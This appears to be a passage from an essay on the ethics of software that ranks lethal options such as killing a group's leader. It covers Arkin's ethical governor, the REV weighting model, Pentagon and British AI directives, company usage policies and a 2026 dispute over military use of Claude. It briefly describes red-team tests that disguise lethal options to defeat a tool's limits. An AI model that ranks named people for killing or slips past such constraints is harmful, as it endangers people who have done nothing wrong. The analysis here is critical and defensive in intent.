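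A reasonable compromise is to separate the people who use the tool from those who maintain its limits. Officers choosing between exposure and arrest would not see an estimated benefit of killing the leader. A review body could check, perhaps once a year, whether the constraints had excluded non-lethal options by mistake, and could use records of past cases to study the effects of removing leaders. Nobody would calculate the benefit of killing a living person to learn what is lost by forbidding it. The public would know less about individual decisions, but the forecasts are too weak for the missing estimate to be of much use.

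### Where lethal options belong

A designer can leave lethal options out of an analytic tool, flag them without ranking them, or include them only after people outside the system have found that the killing would be lawful and morally justified. The best choice depends on who will use the tool.

Police planning tools should leave out lethal options. In peacetime, officers may kill only to stop an imminent threat to life, and an officer facing a gunman has no time to run a program. A plan to kill a suspect at a later date would be unlawful however well it scored. The software should still estimate who might die in each arrest plan. Before the Gibraltar shootings, such a comparison might have shown that arresting the three suspects at the border was safer. If lethal options are left out, a planner may miss a hidden one, such as withdrawing the preacher's guards, so the software still has to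 run the tests for foreseeable deaths.

Academic models need more freedom. To learn whether killing a leader weakens a group, a researcher has to delete leaders from the simulation and see what happens. Banning this experiment would prevent the test most likely to refute Wildman's rule. The software could report the result with a warning that it depends on a death, without scoring it against other policies. The researcher should also keep living people's names out of the data. Readers can still rank the options themselves, as readers of the 2011 paper did, but they then have to choose the aim and make the moral judgement knowingly.

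An army at war may lawfully kill enemy fighters without showing that each killing is a last resort, so a complete ban on lethal options in analytic tools would leave commanders to make those choices without the software. For a leader selected by name, a tool could include a lethal option only after separate findings. Lawyers would first establish from evidence of his conduct that he is a lawful target. Other staff would establish that capture is not feasible and, if the army accepts the last-resort condition, that nothing less harmful would be enough. Both groups should finish before anyone sees the tool's score, because they might otherwise shape their findings to justify it.

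Once they have made those findings, there is no longer any reason for the tool to rank killing against arrest. It can compare times, places and weapons to find the attack least likely to harm anyone else, and it can look for reasons to call the attack off. The findings should also expire. A leader who was beyond the army's reach in March may be living in a town it controls by June, and the old finding about capture would then be false.

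The main danger is that the findings become a formality. An officer might copy last month's legal opinion, or a minister might order staff to admit every name above a certain score. Someone who holds the absolute view will say that this is bound to happen, and that armies should therefore leave lethal options out as well. A consequentialist may object that separate findings waste time while the leader plans more attacks. The procedure makes most sense for people selected in advance, when officials usually have days or weeks, and would be useless in a firefight.

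### What the user should see and who should answer for it

Somebody outside the team that proposed an operation should supply some of the alternatives. Otherwise the team can satisfy a rule requiring non-lethal options by entering a hopeless arrest plan. Each alternative needs a forecast as careful as the one for the favoured option, and the team should give a reason for any it rejects. For the preacher, finding alternatives might mean asking police who know the district how they would arrest him, and asking negotiators whether any of his deputies would talk.

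The tool should show ranges as well as single figures, and show whether anyone has tested the model on groups outside the data used to build it. If the ranges for two options overlap heavily, the tool should not rank one above the other. Officials may dislike this, but a ranking that a small change in the data would alter gives them false confidence.

Before anyone relies on the tool, a separate team should try to defeat the limits, for example by entering lethal options with harmless names. The team needs to run many tests, because even if the software catches all of 50 disguised options, the true failure rate could still be about 6 per cent. The team could also add wrong names to a list and check whether reviewers notice them.

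The system should save the option set, the forecasts, what each reviewer saw and every change to a constraint, in a form that an outside investigator can read. Before the results come in, the ministry should give one named person the authority to approve or refuse, so that nobody can pass the decision to whoever is willing to sign. That person needs enough time to work out whether there are good reasons to refuse, since putting a name on the record does little good if its owner has only 20 seconds to decide.

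### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a prototype that uses hard constraints to control armed robots. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes the governor, a program that sits between the software proposing an attack and the weapon. It is named after the device that limited the speed of steam engines.

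The governor makes its checks in a fixed order. It first requires enough certainty about what the target is. It then tests the proposed attack against prohibitions taken from the laws of war, such as one against firing close to a cultural landmark, and a single violation stops the attack. Next, it checks that the rules for the mission require the attack, not just permit it. Last, it compares weapons and firing positions to find the least harm to bystanders, and stops the attack if even the mildest effective option would do too much harm for the target's importance.

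This order is sound, because no military benefit can make up for a broken prohibition. But the program can apply the prohibitions only to the information it receives. The American targeting database listed the school in Minab as a military site, so a rule against attacking schools would not have protected it. Arkin and his co-workers acknowledged assuming that robots would one day identify targets accurately. The governor also provides for taking a prisoner only when the target has already surrendered or been badly wounded. This is close to the view of Parks, who denied that the law of war requires soldiers to try to capture an enemy first. Someone who accepts the last-resort condition would need to add that step.

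*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program for the robot's operator, who must read the justification for every rule that would require the robot to use lethal force and tick each one separately. The screen also shows how ethicists judged similar missions in the past. The operator then gives final authorisation and accepts responsibility for sending the robot out.

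Only a human, never the robot, may set aside a prohibition, and only after being warned and accepting responsibility. Arkin and colleagues take this exception from Michael Walzer, who thought leaders might have to break the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". Arkin told the technology journalist Paul Hyman that the system would send a message to military lawyers for review afterwards. Arkin hoped this would discourage illegal attacks, but he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use the design.

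An override like this fits threshold deontology and is equally vulnerable to exaggerated forecasts. Review by lawyers helps, but it comes after somebody has died. Requiring a second person's agreement first would be safer, and the governor already requires this for changes to its permanent prohibitions. Operators may also start ticking boxes out of habit. If an operator approves 12 rules in 12 seconds, the record will show little more than who accepted responsibility.

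### A model that weighs moral principles

Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016), in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, took almost the opposite approach. Their Relative Ethical Violation (REV) model compares two military actions by how badly each violates four principles, and recommends the one with the lower weighted total:

total violation = (*w*₁ × harm to civilians) + (*w*₂ × lack of necessity) + (*w*₃ × disproportionate harm) + (*w*₄ × poor prospect of success)

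To find the weights, the researchers wrote six scenarios, each forcing a choice between breaking one principle and another. In one, a country could retake an occupied village by a ground assault that would cause about 700 civilian casualties, or bomb an enemy base and cause about 5,000 military casualties. The researchers received answers from 51 people with military expertise, 35 with humanities expertise and 55 others. The weights that best matched the 86 experts' answers were 1.00 for harm to civilians, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and zero for the prospect of success.

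The model agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with one another, but that was a low standard. The paper's agreement scores imply that the model gave the same answer as an expert about 47 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for two experts and about 36 per cent for an expert and a program answering at random. The researchers tested the model on the same six scenarios they had used to choose the weights, so its performance on new scenarios is unknown.

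The weights look more precise than they are. Each scenario set one principle against one other, and the results suggest that every violation counted equally. If so, only the order of the weights affected the six answers, and weights of 1.00, 0.70, 0.40 and zero would have fitted just as well. But the two sets of weights give opposite recommendations when the choice is between harming civilians and an action that is both unnecessary and disproportionate. With the published weights, the second action totals 0.90 against 1.00 for harming civilians, so the model recommends it. With the alternative weights, it totals 1.10, so the model recommends harming the civilians. The survey gives no reason to prefer either recommendation.

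The REV model is a system of penalties, so it allows a serious violation if the other option looks worse, and it never rejects both. Given a choice between killing a harmless preacher and starving his town, it would suggest the lesser violation. One participant remarked that they could often think of much better options than the two offered, which is the strongest argument for making users supply alternatives. The published decision rule, read literally, also recommends the action that violates the principles more. This is probably only a printing error, but in a working tool it would reverse every recommendation.

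Reed and colleagues intended the model to support commanders, and warned that somebody could manipulate the weights to justify a questionable action. They suggested that future versions might use different weights for different situations. That could make the model more realistic, but it would also give a commander who wanted a particular answer more numbers to adjust. It would be safer to list the principles each option violates and leave out the total.

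### Military rules

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

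The directive hardly applies to the ministry's tool. It covers weapons that select and attack targets, and a program that ranks the preacher first and waits for an officer's approval is not a weapon. The tool's makers could comply fully and still give the officer a list headed by a man who has done nothing wrong. The directive's term "appropriate" can also be read in different ways, and the directive sets no minimum time for a decision.

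British rules go further than the American directive. A 2022 policy statement opposed weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement suited to the context. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that applies throughout defence and so covers advisory tools. It requires teams to assess ethical risks and requires parts of the organisation to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, whereas the American directive names no responsible official for such tools. But JSP 936 does not require non-lethal alternatives or prohibit a program from ranking people to be killed.

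The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends that armies use decision-support systems to support human judgement rather than replace it, that users be able to question the output and check it against other information, and that commanders slow down when the law requires more careful thought. These recommendations would have helped at Minab, but they do not bind any government. An army that wants to attack a thousand targets in a day will find the advice to slow down the hardest to follow.

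None of these documents requires a hard constraint on what software may recommend. They regulate how people use the recommendations, so much depends on reviewers, who have often performed poorly under pressure.

### Company rules and the dispute over military use

Companies that sell language models set their own limits. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it dropped that wording. Its public policy of October 2025 forbids using its models to develop, obtain or use weapons, and requires its approval for national-security work. Anthropic's public rules forbid designing weapons and inciting violence. In 2024 it announced that it could make exceptions for selected government agencies, allowing them, for example, to analyse foreign intelligence, but not to design or use weapons.

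The exceptions led to a public dispute in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which it thought current models could not handle reliably. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related Pentagon order.

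OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. It said that its models would not direct autonomous weapons or carry out mass domestic surveillance. The contract wording it released, which cites Directive 3000.09, allows all lawful uses but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Critics pointed out that the Pentagon can rewrite its policies. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, and that its engineers and technical controls provide further protection.

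Each side had a serious argument. An elected government should not have to ask a company's permission for each lawful operation, and officers cannot rely on software that may refuse at a critical moment. But a company knows more than its customer about where its model fails, and it need not sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. A government that treats a supplier as a security risk for calling a use unsafe discourages other suppliers from being frank.

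The dispute was about weapons that act without a person. Neither of the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude would cover a model that ranks targets for an officer, as Claude reportedly did for the strikes on Iran. A company that wanted to limit lethal recommendations would need a separate contract term. It could forbid the customer to use its model to rank named people for killing, or require the customer to complete the legal findings first. It would also need a way to check compliance, which on a classified network might depend on what the customer was willing to show.

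### Publishing a lethal result

A modeller who discovers something like Wildman's criterion must decide what to tell the public. The team behind the religion models favoured openness. Shults told Samuel that the code was always online, and conceded that someone could use it to work out how to make people more anxious and hostile to outsiders. Wildman described the models as "equal-opportunity insight generators" that would identify targets for anyone who took a military approach. The team was also building a website where people who could not program could make their own simulations.

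Their best argument is that openness lets other people find mistakes. Because Wildman and Sosis published their formulas and results, anyone can see how little charisma mattered in the simulation and cite that as a reason not to choose targets by charisma. If an intelligence agency had found the same rule in secret, its officers might have kept using it, with nobody outside to correct them.

Shults's other argument, that less scrupulous people will do the work anyway, is much weaker. As the Prindle Institute replied, it excuses nobody from responsibility for his own part. It might still matter to a consequentialist if an open model helped people defend themselves against a secret one, but somebody would have to show that it does. The Prindle Institute also doubts that speaking out about the dangers would reduce the damage much. A warning may still stop a careless user, though not a determined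 one, and an official who has read it can no longer claim that he did not know the dangers.

The risk of publishing research depends on what is released. A general finding that consistent leaders help groups to last gives a would-be killer little he could not have guessed. Working code lets him test the idea on a group of his choice. A trained model with data on living preachers would do most of the analysis for him, and a ranked list of their names would be close to incitement. A researcher can publish the general finding and the formulas, withhold data about living people, and let qualified critics examine the rest under supervision.

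Biologists faced a similar choice in 2011, when two teams altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out important details. The following spring it changed its mind about the revised papers, though its vote on one was divided, and both appeared in full in 2012. By then the researchers had discussed the work with colleagues and at a conference. Deciding what to release is easier before the work starts than after a journal has accepted the paper.

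Professional codes give modellers some help in setting these limits. In 1986 the simulation specialist John McLeod was already asking about the ethics of advising presidents, and in 2002 Tuncer Ören and colleagues produced a code for the profession. Shults and Wildman report in *Ethics, Computer Simulation, and the Future of Humanity* that many modelling societies have adopted it. The code tells members to disclose a model's assumptions and known limits, to make clear when the model applies, and to caution against relying on results that nobody has properly validated.

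An official who received the 2011 result with all those warnings would have little excuse for using it to choose targets. But the code does not forbid modellers to recommend killing someone. Neither do the guidelines in Shults and colleagues, which ask modellers to state their values and name the ethical theory that guides them. A modeller who disclosed that he was a consequentialist could follow those guidelines and still publish a list of people to kill.

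Agent-based modellers have since drafted an ethical code for their field. They suggest asking at each stage who chose the question, what the simplifications leave out, and whether the people affected by a decision had any say in it. The last question would be awkward for a ministry modelling the death of a preacher, but the ministry could at least ask members of his community what they thought would happen. They might know who would succeed him.

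These codes have little force, because nobody needs a licence to write a simulation and an expelled member can go on working. Journals and funders have more influence, since they can refuse to publish or pay. They could require authors to say whether a result might favour killing or a disaster, what evidence would be missing if somebody acted on it, and which less harmful uses they recommend. The 2011 paper could have done this in a few sentences, by stating that the program never removed a leader, that charisma had little measurable effect, and that none of the traits it measured shows that a person has done anything wrong.
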